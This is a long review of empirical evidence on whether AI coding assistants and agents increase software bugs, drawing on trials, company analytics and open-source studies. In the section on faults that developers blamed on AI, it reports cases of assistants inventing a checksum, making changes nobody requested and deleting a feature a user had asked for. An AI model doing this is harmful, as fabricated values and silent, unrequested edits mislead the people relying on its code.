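How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, so the more able or curious ones may have asked more questions.

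The quiz measured understanding right after a short session, and some people might have caught up later. Still, debugging is the skill programmers most need when a model writes the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents similarly improved productivity but harmed understanding. If juniors learn less from each task, they may keep introducing bugs at a beginner's rate for longer, even while the tools improve their current work.

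### Beginners and experienced programmers

In most of the trials, AI sped up less experienced people more. Peng and colleagues estimated that Copilot saved about 8 fewer minutes for each extra year of experience, though this trend narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Junior developers gained more in Cui and colleagues' trials, and so did people less proficient in Python at ANZ Bank. The Google trial found the opposite, with senior engineers faster than juniors when both had AI.

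Larger gains for juniors would increase their share of the code. Suppose juniors write 40 of every 100 units of code with 6 escaped bugs per unit, and seniors write 60 with 4 per unit. If AI raises juniors' output by 40% and seniors' by 10% without changing either bug rate, the average rises only from 4.8 to 4.9 bugs per unit, while total bugs rise by 25%. The effect of this shift among professionals on the average bug rate is therefore likely to be small compared with the effect newcomers could have.

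The trials provide less evidence on whether AI changes the quality of beginners' code more than experts'. In Perry and colleagues' pooled analysis, people who had never taken a security class had lower odds of a secure answer than people who had, and the gap was about as large as the one between people with and without the assistant. People without security experience also copied more of the assistant's output directly, 22% against 9% on the encryption task and 25% against 7% on the database task, with little or no difference on the other three tasks. The analysis didn't test whether the assistant harmed inexperienced people's code more, and with only 14 people in the control group it could hardly have done so.

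In an experiment by Borg and colleagues, one person wrote the first version of the code and a second person extended it. The extended code's CodeHealth score was about 0.16 points higher when an advanced Java developer rather than a beginner had written the first version. It was about 0.10 points higher when a habitual AI user had written the first version with AI rather than without it. Both effects are tiny on a 10-point scale. But advanced developers' first versions had test coverage about 10 percentage points lower than beginners'.

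Experience alone may not teach people to check AI-generated code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional practice, links incomplete checking to developers losing their understanding of their own code. It concludes that people can be trained to work well with AI, but that seniority doesn't reliably teach this skill. The study isn't an experiment, but its conclusion is consistent with the spreadsheet research, in which experienced people inspected files faster without finding more errors.

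In *Can you feel the vibes?*, Gama, Calegario and colleagues (2025) observed people more like the newcomers. At their nine-hour event at a Brazilian university, 31 undergraduates, some from subjects such as film and design, built software by describing it to AI tools. All nine teams produced working demonstrations without asking the mentors for technical help. But the code was uneven in quality and needed rework, and the teams did little of what professionals do to prevent bugs. The study had no control group and did not count bugs. Gama and colleagues also cite a study in which less experienced students wrote vaguer requests, while advanced students reviewed and changed the code more often. Both differences would raise newcomers' bug rate.

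No randomised trial appears to have counted the bugs in software that non-programmers built with coding agents. Non-programmers couldn't complete the task without AI, so a useful trial would give them and professionals the same agent and the same job, then have experts count the bugs left in each program. Researchers could also give a random half of the non-programmers an automatic reviewer to measure how much of the gap it closes.

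### Short tasks and rare bugs

Most of these experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and the researchers examined the code soon after people handed it in. They couldn't detect bugs that appear only after months of use, or when one part of a large system changes and another doesn't. They also counted bugs before any colleague had reviewed the code. The students' C program had 150 security bugs per 1,000 lines, far above the figures for finished software.

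Students took part in both security experiments, and it is hard to say how that affects the results. Professionals know more about security than students and have more reason to test their work. But newcomers know less than computer science students, so the results may be too optimistic for them.

Perry et al. and Sandoval et al. also used 2022 versions of Codex, which often suggested unsafe libraries that current models would be more likely to avoid. Current agents correct some of their own errors before anyone sees the code. Better models have probably shrunk the difference in security, but people may check a good tool less carefully than a bad one. Repeating Perry et al.'s five tasks with a current agent would show which effect is larger.

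Small samples make it especially hard to study serious bugs, which are rare. Suppose 2% of programs written without AI contain a serious flaw and AI doubles this to 4%. A trial with one program per person would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 29 people in the AI group, the size of Sandoval and colleagues' groups, there would be a 31% chance that nobody's program had the flaw. The security experiments avoided this problem by using tasks in which mistakes are common, so they can compare two groups but can't estimate how often serious bugs occur in ordinary work. Cui and colleagues had enough people to look for rarer bugs, but their only measure of code quality was whether builds succeeded.

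## Bug records inside companies

Unlike the short experiments, company records cover real work over months or years. They include reviewers' comments on each change, bugs that colleagues and customers reported later, and the times of service outages, so they can help test whether reviewers keep up with AI-written code. However, nobody assigned the AI tools at random, and the records contain little about newcomers because nearly all the people in them are professionals.

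### Defects at a car maker

Most company studies count traces of bugs, such as tickets or reverts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured defects more directly in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, using the development logs of a large Chinese car manufacturer that had adopted an assistant similar to Copilot. They used difference-in-differences to estimate how adoption changed defect density and severity, and also compared two ways of using the assistant.

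| | Defect density | Severity of defects |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the assistant | No significant fall | Higher |
| Using code completion | Lower | Higher |
| Using chat | Higher | Higher |

Average severity can rise even if the number of serious bugs does not. Suppose hand-written code has 10 defects per 1,000 lines, of which 2 are serious. If code completion prevents 3 of the minor ones, the total falls to 7 and the serious share rises from 20% to 29%. The results for code completion fit this harmless explanation, because models are good at avoiding routine mistakes. The results for chat do not, because each line of code causes more trouble if defects become both more common and more severe on average.

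But the developers chose when to use chat. A programmer probably accepts completions in code she knows well and opens the chat window when she is stuck, and difficult code has more and worse bugs with or without an assistant. The gap between chat and completion is consistent with the two security experiments, since the assistant appeared to do more harm in the one where people could paste in whole answers. Coding agents also produce whole pieces of code, as chat does, though they can test it first. Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from one manufacturer and an older kind of assistant, so it is weak evidence about the effects of agents at other companies.

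### More code, but little more finished work

The largest study of agents inside companies, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that managers use to track their engineering teams' work. The events include code changes on GitHub, meetings, and progress on tasks in Jira, a program in which teams list their work and mark it as done.

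Chen and Stratton built a comparison group from firms that adopted AI tools at different times. If one firm adopts agents in March and a similar firm adopts them in November, what happens at the second firm during those eight months shows what would probably have happened at the first without agents. The comparison fails if the timing depends on how the firms were already changing. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing mostly depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take. That is plausible for many firms, but a firm under pressure to release products quickly might rush a tool through approval, and the same pressure could cause bugs.

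The older AI assistants had small effects. Firms that adopted them made 9% more commits, a statistically significant rise, and wrote 12% more lines of code, which was not significant. Agents had much larger effects. Chen and Stratton have since updated the paper. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the November version, which covers 655 firms up to August 2026. The table's review figures for the August version come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article that AI wrote from the paper.

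| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Small, not significant | +14%, borderline |
| Time to review a pull request | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

A Jira issue usually counts as resolved once its code is running in the live product, so the number of resolved issues is a fair measure of finished work. In the August version of their paper, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished work, but in the November version they estimate a rise of 13.7%. Newer agents may be getting more work finished, though the set of firms also changed between the versions. In both versions, the amount of code grew much faster than finished work. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms were resolving fewer but larger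 issues. They predicted how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average.

### Why reviewers send more code back

Pipeline Mag reports that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

Suppose a firm used to submit 100 pull requests a month, and reviewers sent back 13. With agents it submits 123, and reviewers send back about 31. The number that pass the first time rises only from 87 to 92, so most of the extra pull requests need correction and a second review, which both take time. This largely explains why 23% more pull requests led to so little extra finished work.

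In Chen and Stratton's model, agents can overload reviewers by giving them more pull requests to read or by submitting worse ones that need more repair. In the example, 123 pull requests of the old quality would have led to 16 returns, so volume accounts for only 3 of the 18 extra returns and the higher return rate accounts for the other 15. The average size of a pull request did not change significantly, so reviewers were not simply reading longer ones.

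The remedy depends on the cause. A firm can handle a larger volume of code by having more people review it. Chen and Stratton write that if the problem is the quality of the drafts, a solution "would require improvements in the technology itself".

Reviewers might also have become stricter while the code stayed the same. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. The tools may therefore still be at fault, but the rule would raise the number of returns even if the next year's code were better. According to Woodruff, this was one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how many firms did the same. Reviewers may also ask more questions when they suspect that the submitter didn't write the code and can't explain it.

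Most review comments concern maintainability, so a pull request can be sent back without containing a bug. The near doubling in returns is good evidence that AI-written drafts make more work for reviewers, but weaker evidence that they contain twice as many faults. A company could test whether stricter rules for AI code explain the increase by hiding from reviewers which pull requests came from an agent. If reviewers still sent the agent's work back more often, the rules could not be the reason.

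### How firms responded

At these firms, people moved from writing code to reviewing it. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The number of lines grew by 44%, so each line got about as much review time as before. Professional teams can therefore avoid at least part of the loss of attention that the pessimists expect, but they spend some of the time AI saved them on review.

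They may not be able to keep doing this. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Woodruff concludes that a firm's capacity to review depends on how many people understand each part of its software, and that hiring can't quickly increase that number. The junior engineer's project is an extreme case. Only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that person had time to look at the junior's work about once a week.

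Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, their model projects that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%. The exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap between them gives managers a strong reason to hurry reviewers. Woodruff points out that managers can't tell from a dashboard whether reviewers have become faster at understanding code or have started approving it without reading it. Approval times fall in both cases, but more bugs escape when reviewers don't read the code.

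### Whether more bugs get through

Jellyfish summed up one finding from a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's study, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, as "code quality doesn't seem to be suffering". The November version includes a direct check, the number of Jira bug reports per developer. The estimated change after firms adopted agents was a very slight fall, which was not significant.

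Each developer now produces more, so a flat number of bug reports per developer means a falling rate by most other measures. If reports per developer stay the same while lines of code per developer rise by 44%, reports per line fall by about 31%. The same calculation gives a fall of 26% per pull request and 12% per resolved issue. The last figure matters most to customers, but it depends on the borderline estimate of finished work.

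This is the best evidence so far that agents have not caused a large increase in bugs in professional teams' products. It also fits the review data, since reviewers send back twice as large a share of the code and may be catching the extra faults before release. Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that teams using AI ship more and break more, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

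He still had two reservations. Companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and a count of Jira bug reports doesn't measure how severe the bugs were. The paper has no data on outages. Two other problems could hide an increase in bugs. Many firms adopted agents only recently, so bugs that take a year to surface are not yet in the count. Engineers may also file fewer tickets once an agent can fix a small bug in minutes, because writing the ticket takes longer than fixing the bug. Together these problems could hide a modest rise in bugs, though neither is likely to hide a doubling.

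### From commits to releases

A bug reaches users only if somebody releases the code that contains it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI is released. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. By 2025, many developers who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. They also checked that the two groups followed the same trend before adoption, and tested the method by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

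The May 2026 version covers more than 100,000 developers. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

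Demirer and colleagues have since revised the study. According to Pipeline Mag, the new version covers more than 500,000 developers and puts commits at 3.4 times and projects at 1.8 times the level without AI, while releases remain at 1.3 times. The gap between writing and releasing software is therefore wider in the larger sample. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer and colleagues did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because such agents can't release software directly. The figure for releases therefore reflects only autocomplete and agents that work alongside a person.

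Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How easily one can replace the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. At 1 or above, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of human effort. At 0.25 it can't. If code and human effort have equal weight (an assumption made here only to keep the sum simple) and both start at 1, then

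output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Making code free and unlimited raises it by only 26%, because output is still limited by the work people do to decide what to build, check that it works and prepare it for release.

Users have some protection from bugs because releases grew much less than code. If all of the 17-fold increase in code had reached users with the same number of bugs per line, they would have received 17 times as many bugs. If each release instead contains as many bugs as before, the 30% rise in releases means 30% more bugs. The true figure could be higher, because each release may now contain more code, or lower, because some of the extra lines are tests. A 30% rise in total bugs would be a fall of more than 90% per line written, so a falling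 rate per line on GitHub would not mean that users get fewer bugs.

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores. Since mid-2025 the number has risen sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen more mildly on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The number of faulty apps has therefore probably grown faster than the number of people who run into their faults. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the apps lack users because they are poor or because people take time to discover them.

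The app store data include no direct measure of bugs, so quality had to be inferred from ratings and downloads. The data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use, so a mistake in a payroll or stock system would not appear in them.

### What Jellyfish found with OpenAI

Companies that sell engineering analytics publish their own figures, usually sooner than academics do. One of them, Jellyfish, worked with OpenAI to analyze data from more than 500 companies. It defined a company's adoption rate as the share of coding days on which its engineers used AI. It then compared weeks with high and low adoption, counting each week at each company as one data point.

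| | No AI use | AI use on every coding day |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per engineer | 1.36 | 2.90 |
| Median cycle time, in hours | 16.7 | 12.7 |
| Share of pull requests linked to a bug ticket | 7.5% | 9.5% |

The share of pull requests that fix bugs grew by about a quarter, but engineers at high adoption also submit twice as many pull requests. As a result, the number of bug fixes per engineer rises from about 0.10 to 0.28, or 2.7 times.

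These figures can't show whether programmers introduced more bugs or fixed more old ones. Most long-lived products have a backlog of known, unfixed bugs. If a team has an agent fix 50 of them, it gets 50 more bug-fix pull requests and a better product. Jellyfish says elsewhere that many companies use AI this way because maintenance is less risky than building new customer-facing features. But new bugs in AI-written code would also lead to more bug-fix pull requests. An analyst could distinguish the two causes by checking when the faulty lines were written, or whether the backlog is growing or shrinking.

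Jellyfish found no comparable rise in reverts and took this as a sign that AI isn't causing major quality problems. That inference is reasonable for severe bugs, since teams usually revert a change that breaks something important. It is weaker for ordinary bugs, which seldom lead to a revert. Agents may make reverts rarer still, because a team that once reverted a faulty change might now ask an agent to fix it. The share of reverts could then stay level even if bugs became more common.

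Analyses of the same platform's data also differ on speed. Jellyfish found that pull requests moved 24% faster at high adoption, while Chen and Stratton found that reviews took about 50% longer. Jellyfish's analysis was earlier and measured cycle time rather than review time. Chen and Stratton's design is also stronger, because they followed the same firms before and after adoption. Jellyfish compared company-weeks, which mixes the effect of AI with any tendency of fast, modern companies to adopt it more eagerly. The rise in bug fixes at high adoption has the same weakness.

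### The Faros reports

Faros, another analytics company, has published much more alarming figures. Its 2025 report used data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams, and its *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Both compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The table combines figures from *The Acceleration Whiplash* and two other Faros publications, *Frequently Asked Questions* and *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*.

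| Change from low to high AI use | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16% |
| Median time in review | +91% | +441% |
| Size of pull requests | +154% | +51% |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | Not measured | +243% |

*Key Takeaways* labels the growth in bugs per developer "Accelerating", but the 2026 report warns against that reading. The two reports cover different sets of teams, so Faros can't claim a precise trend from one year to the next.

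The 2025 report also described AI-assisted code as buggier, which does not follow from its numbers. If developers merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs, bugs per pull request fell by about 45%. In the 2026 report, Faros says bugs rose 54% per developer and 28.7% per pull request. It also says developers completed 33.7% more tasks and 66.2% more epics, which are large features or projects made up of many tasks. This implies that bugs rose about 15% per task and fell about 7% per epic. The arithmetic is rough, since Faros may not have measured every figure on the same teams, but it shows how much of the alarm comes from counting bugs per developer.

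The incident figures are harder to reconcile. Faros reports 58% more incidents a month and 243% more incidents per pull request. Both could be true of the same teams only if merged pull requests had fallen by more than half, but Faros reports a 16% rise per developer. The figures may come from different teams, or a few teams with very few pull requests may have pushed up the ratio. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) adds that Faros didn't trace incidents to particular changes, so the ratio can't show that a given pull request became three times as likely to cause an incident.

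A more basic weakness is that most teams used AI more over time, so their quarters of lowest use mostly came before their quarters of highest use. This makes Faros's analysis close to a before-and-after comparison. Over two years, recorded bugs and incidents may rise for reasons other than AI, such as a product gaining customers who report more bugs or a company recording incidents more carefully. Faros also published only statistically significant results with data from at least six companies. Requiring significance removes measures that hardly changed, so the published results exaggerate the average change.

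Faros also reports that teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any review. Chen and Stratton found that firms put more labour into review, but both can happen at the same firm if reviewers spend longer on the changes they read and let others through. How much the increase matters depends on the starting level. It could be a rise from 2 unreviewed pull requests in every 100 to fewer than 3, or from 40 to more than 50.

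All three companies have a commercial interest in what they report. OpenAI sells coding tools and benefits from reports that they do little harm. Jellyfish's product measures the impact of AI, which makes it easier to sell to managers who think adoption is worthwhile. Faros sells a platform for controlling how engineering teams use AI, which is likely to appeal to managers who fear a surge of bugs. Chen and Stratton also depend on Jellyfish for their data, but they say the company checked their manuscript only for confidential information. Their study has the strongest design and the most independence of the studies of agents, so its finding of no significant change in bug reports should count for more than the rise in bug fixes that Jellyfish found or the rise in bugs per developer that Faros found.

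## Bug records in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish the whole history of their code, so researchers can scan every version and follow a change for months after the merge, which company records rarely allow. But no project keeps a full list of which changes an AI wrote, and few record their bugs reliably, so most studies of these projects count warnings from static-analysis tools instead of bugs.

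### Finding the AI-written code

Researchers look for traces that AI tools leave. Some agents submit work from their own accounts. Others add a line to the commit message naming the tool as a co-author, or put the tool's name in the branch name. AI code editors such as Cursor often leave only a configuration file, in which developers write instructions for the AI. The file shows that somebody set up the tool, and roughly when, but not which lines the tool wrote.

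Each method misses a lot of AI code. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods to search more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025. Searching only for Claude's own account would have found 28,154 of these, or 3.3%. Even the larger figure is a minimum, because some AI code leaves no trace.

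Studies of pull requests also cover different tools from studies of commits. A list of agents' pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed use of Claude Code, while a search of commits missed nearly all the projects that used OpenAI's Codex. Pull requests by Codex and Cursor were mostly new features, while commits by Claude Code and similar tools were mostly maintenance. Using only one of these records could therefore make a difference between kinds of work look like a difference between tools.

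Researchers treat AI code without a label as human. Suppose people introduce 10 bugs per 100 changes and AI tools introduce 15. If an AI wrote 40% of the changes that look human, the apparent human rate is 12, and the AI changes look 25% buggier instead of 50%. Hidden AI use therefore makes the two groups look more alike than they are, whichever has fewer bugs.

### Projects before and after adopting AI

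Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University avoid labelling individual changes by following whole projects over time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines 806 GitHub projects that added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers matched these with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language and had been similarly active in the months before. They used difference-in-differences to estimate Cursor's effect. Each month they ran SonarQube on the code to count warnings and measure cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to understand.

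In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied nearly the same method to agents that submit their own pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They treated a project's first agent pull request as the start of adoption, and studied 401 projects with no trace of an AI editor separately from 117 that had used one before.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no AI editor | Agents, AI editor already in use |
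|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

In their first month using Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as they would have otherwise and made 55% more commits. These gains had disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

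Agents raised output for longer, but only in projects that had no AI editor. Six months after adoption, these projects were still adding far more lines than expected. Where developers already used an AI editor, commits rose by 16% to 28% in the first few months, but output then fell below the expected level. That group had only 73 comparison projects, so the size of the later drop is uncertain. Code complexity stayed high in both groups.

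Warnings probably rose because the projects had more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for the growth of each codebase in a second analysis, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher after the same adjustment, which is better evidence that the code itself had changed.

In the projects that already had an AI editor, complexity rose by 43% even though output did not grow, so more code can't explain the rise. However, complexity was already above the expected level two months before the first agent pull request, so something else, such as a major new feature, may have started the rise. Agarwal and colleagues call these early differences concerning, but they don't think they are widespread enough to invalidate the comparison.

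Neither study counts bugs, though complex code may lead to them later. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, developers extended AI-assisted code about as easily as hand-written code. But they worked on a single feature, while the GitHub projects accumulated code for months. Half of the Cursor projects also had three contributors or fewer, so the AI code in many of them probably got much less review than it would at a company.

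He and colleagues found that projects slow down as warnings and complexity build up. But they estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's boost, and it rose by only 42%. They suspect that many developers lost patience with the tool and stopped using it. In line with this, output stayed higher in months when someone was still editing the Cursor files.

Developers on the comparison projects could have used ChatGPT or Copilot without leaving a trace. The estimates therefore measure the effect of adding Cursor or an agent to normal practice in 2024 and 2025, which already included some AI. The tools have also improved since then.

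### Warnings in commits labelled as AI

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, studied 302,579 commits with a label from Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, in 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars each (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"). They scanned the affected files before and after each commit and attributed a warning to the commit only if the warning was new and concerned a line the commit had changed.

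| Type of issue | Issues introduced | Share of issues | Share of commits that introduced any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 9.1% |

A code smell is a sign of poor structure, such as a variable that nothing uses or a command to ignore every error, but code with smells can still work correctly. The correctness issues are the closest to bugs, and only about 1 commit in 180 introduced any. More than 80% of these issues were references to a name that the scanner could not find. For example, Devin added a line to Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool, that used an undefined variable, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

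The true number of bugs could be much higher, since scanners miss most errors where code runs but doesn't do what the programmer intended. But two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand and found that about 14% were not real issues.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still in their project's latest version. The share was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old, which suggests that developers remove most issues early or leave them for a long time. Some removals were accidental, since an issue also counted as removed if somebody deleted or rewrote the file.

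AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they introduced. But they introduced about three security issues for every two they fixed.

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones because they could not be sure which unlabelled commits were free of AI, so we can't tell from their figures whether AI code has more issues than human code. The survival rate is also hard to judge, since they cite earlier research in which smells in human code lasted a long time too. Issues per commit ranged from 0.89 for Devin to 1.95 for Claude, but people may use the tools for different jobs and in commits of different sizes.

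### Agents and people in the same projects

Kraishan (2026, *Not All Agents Are Equal*) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people, all dated from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan then followed the merged ones for 90 days to see whether developers undid them.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
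| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Across all five agents, about 7.7% of pull requests were reverted, well below the human rate. That figure mostly reflects Codex, which wrote three-quarters of the agents' pull requests, and the jobs people gave it. The other four agents together had a rate of about 13%, slightly worse than people's.

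The revert count is also rough. For each pull request, Kraishan looked at later commits to the file it had changed most, and counted a revert if a commit message sounded like one. The method would also count a commit that undid somebody else's change to the same file, so it could overstate how often pull requests to frequently changed files were reverted. This may be why the human rate is as high as 11.5%.

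The human pull requests all came from 810 projects that also used agents. The revert table covers 23,248 agent pull requests, but agents made only 9,750 pull requests in those projects, so more than half of the agents' results come from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. Projects may differ in how often they undo changes, and a stricter comparison would use only the 810 shared projects.

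Kraishan also searched the added code for risky patterns, such as a password written into the program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, so it had more chances to include a risky line. Claude Code's pull requests needed about a tenth as many follow-up commits per changed line as people's did, but this comparison is skewed in its favour because its pull requests were nearly ten times as long and Kraishan counted follow-ups in only one file of each.

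*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* comes closer to counting bugs. The study compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, matched by project and period, all from popular Python projects. It traced later bug fixes back to the changes that seemed to have introduced the bugs. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often than people's in all four periods, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, and even then it was tiny.

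In an earlier test that the study cites, this tracing method found 67% of the changes that had introduced bugs, but only 39% of the changes it flagged had introduced one. Errors like these can hide a real difference. If 100 of every 1,000 human changes and 150 of every 1,000 agent changes contained a bug, a method with this accuracy would flag about 172 human changes and 200 agent changes, so a 50% gap would look like a 16% gap. The study is good evidence that agents' merged code was not several times buggier than people's, but it could easily miss a moderate gap in either direction.

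People probably also gave agents easier tasks. The study found that they used agents most for documentation, updates to outside components, and tests, and a mistake in documentation can't crash a program. Matching by project and period doesn't account for this, so a better comparison would also match by type of task.

Reviewers removed some of the agents' worst work before merging. Maintainers merged about 85% of human pull requests, while the estimated rates for agents ranged from 43% for Devin to 84% for Claude. Merged code is the right code to study for learning how many bugs reach users, but it is little help in judging how good the agents' drafts were or how much review they needed.

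CodeRabbit, the company whose AI reviewer Lin and colleagues studied, examined draft code in a 2025 report on 470 open-source pull requests. It counted an average of 10.83 issues in each pull request that people had written with AI, 68% more than the 6.45 in the others. These issues are findings by an automated reviewer, not confirmed bugs, and Lin and colleagues found that developers rejected more than half of the CodeRabbit comments they replied to.

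The comparison also doesn't control for pull request size, project or type of task. If the AI pull requests were 68% longer, the two groups would have the same number of issues per line. CodeRabbit sells code review, so it benefits when companies think AI code needs more of it. The figure is weak evidence about bugs, though its direction fits the company data in which reviewers sent back more pull requests after firms adopted agents. Agents' drafts may well contain more problems than people's, while their merged code contains about as many as people's if somebody reviews it.

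### Faults that developers blamed on AI

Some developers say in a commit message that they are repairing an AI's mistake. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched for such messages in public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025. They read 914 candidates and confirmed 230, such as "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot". They also read 299 conversations with ChatGPT in which the model had apologised or admitted a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who program with AI. From these sources they listed 87 types of issue.

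About 39% of the cases were faults in what the program did, and 25% were errors that typically stop code from building or running, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Compilers and tests catch many of the build and run errors quickly, and the faults in what the program did include more of the bugs that could go undetected. In one project, Copilot updated a security library to a new version and made up the checksum, a code that verifies the download, so the script would have rejected the correct file. In another, it sorted a poll's options alphabetically without being asked.

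Programmers catch many of the largest mistakes before they commit the code. The model took the wrong approach to the whole problem in 54 cases in the conversations, but in only 7 in the commits. Studies of committed code alone will therefore underestimate how often models make such mistakes, though this matters less for counting the bugs that reach users. Catching these mistakes depends on somebody noticing them, and the people in these conversations were mostly developers sharing links on GitHub.

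The code was also often incomplete, failing on unusual input in 44 cases and leaving out part of what the user wanted in about 50. One developer asked ChatGPT to extend a program and found that it had deleted a feature she had requested earlier. Newcomers are likely to miss this kind of fault because the new feature works and nothing on the screen shows that an old one is gone.

Tufano and colleagues identified a cause for 186 of the issues. The model caused 116, for example by losing track of a long conversation or referring to a function that didn't exist. The other 70 came from the request, which was usually incomplete or ambiguous.

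The study covers faults that people noticed and described, so its data is closer to real bugs than a scanner's warnings are. But it can't give a bug rate. Developers rarely write down that an AI caused a bug, which is why almost four years of public commits yielded only 230 confirmed cases. There is also no list of human faults collected in the same way to compare them with. Eight of the 20 people interviewed thought many AI faults resembled human ones, and three compared them to the mistakes of junior developers.

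### Vulnerabilities in published code

Andročec cites two further results, both on security. Fu and colleagues (2025) examined code on GitHub that developers had generated with Copilot and similar assistants, and found security weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. Many of these weaknesses may not be exploitable. These rates are much higher than the 2.9% Kraishan reported for agent pull requests, but the two studies looked for different weaknesses in different kinds of code, so the gap doesn't show that newer tools are safer.

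The Vibe Security Radar, a project at Georgia Tech, traces published vulnerabilities back to commits that an AI wrote. This is better evidence of harm than a scanner's warning, because each case is a flaw that somebody found serious enough to report. According to Andročec, the project's monthly count of these vulnerabilities rose through early 2026.

A rising count of vulnerabilities traced to AI code doesn't show that the code is becoming less secure. Khosravani and Mockus found that commits labeled as an AI agent's grew from about 75,000 a month in December 2024 to more than 320,000 by April 2026, partly because their later data covered more projects. If vulnerabilities per commit stayed the same, their number would still have roughly quadrupled. More people are also searching for flaws, often with AI, which can also raise the count. To find out whether AI code is riskier than human code,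 researchers would need to trace vulnerabilities in human code the same way and divide each count by the amount of code that group wrote.

The Radar also misses vulnerabilities in unlabeled AI code. Published vulnerabilities mostly concern software that many people use. If a newcomer builds a booking app for a hairdresser and it exposes the customers' phone numbers, the flaw will probably never be counted.

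## Applications built by people who cannot program

Newcomers rarely appear in the bug records of companies or open-source projects. The best evidence about their software is a security audit of 200 live applications that AI wrote almost entirely. Companies that sell AI app builders also publish user numbers, and a few users have described what they built and what went wrong.

### How many newcomers there are

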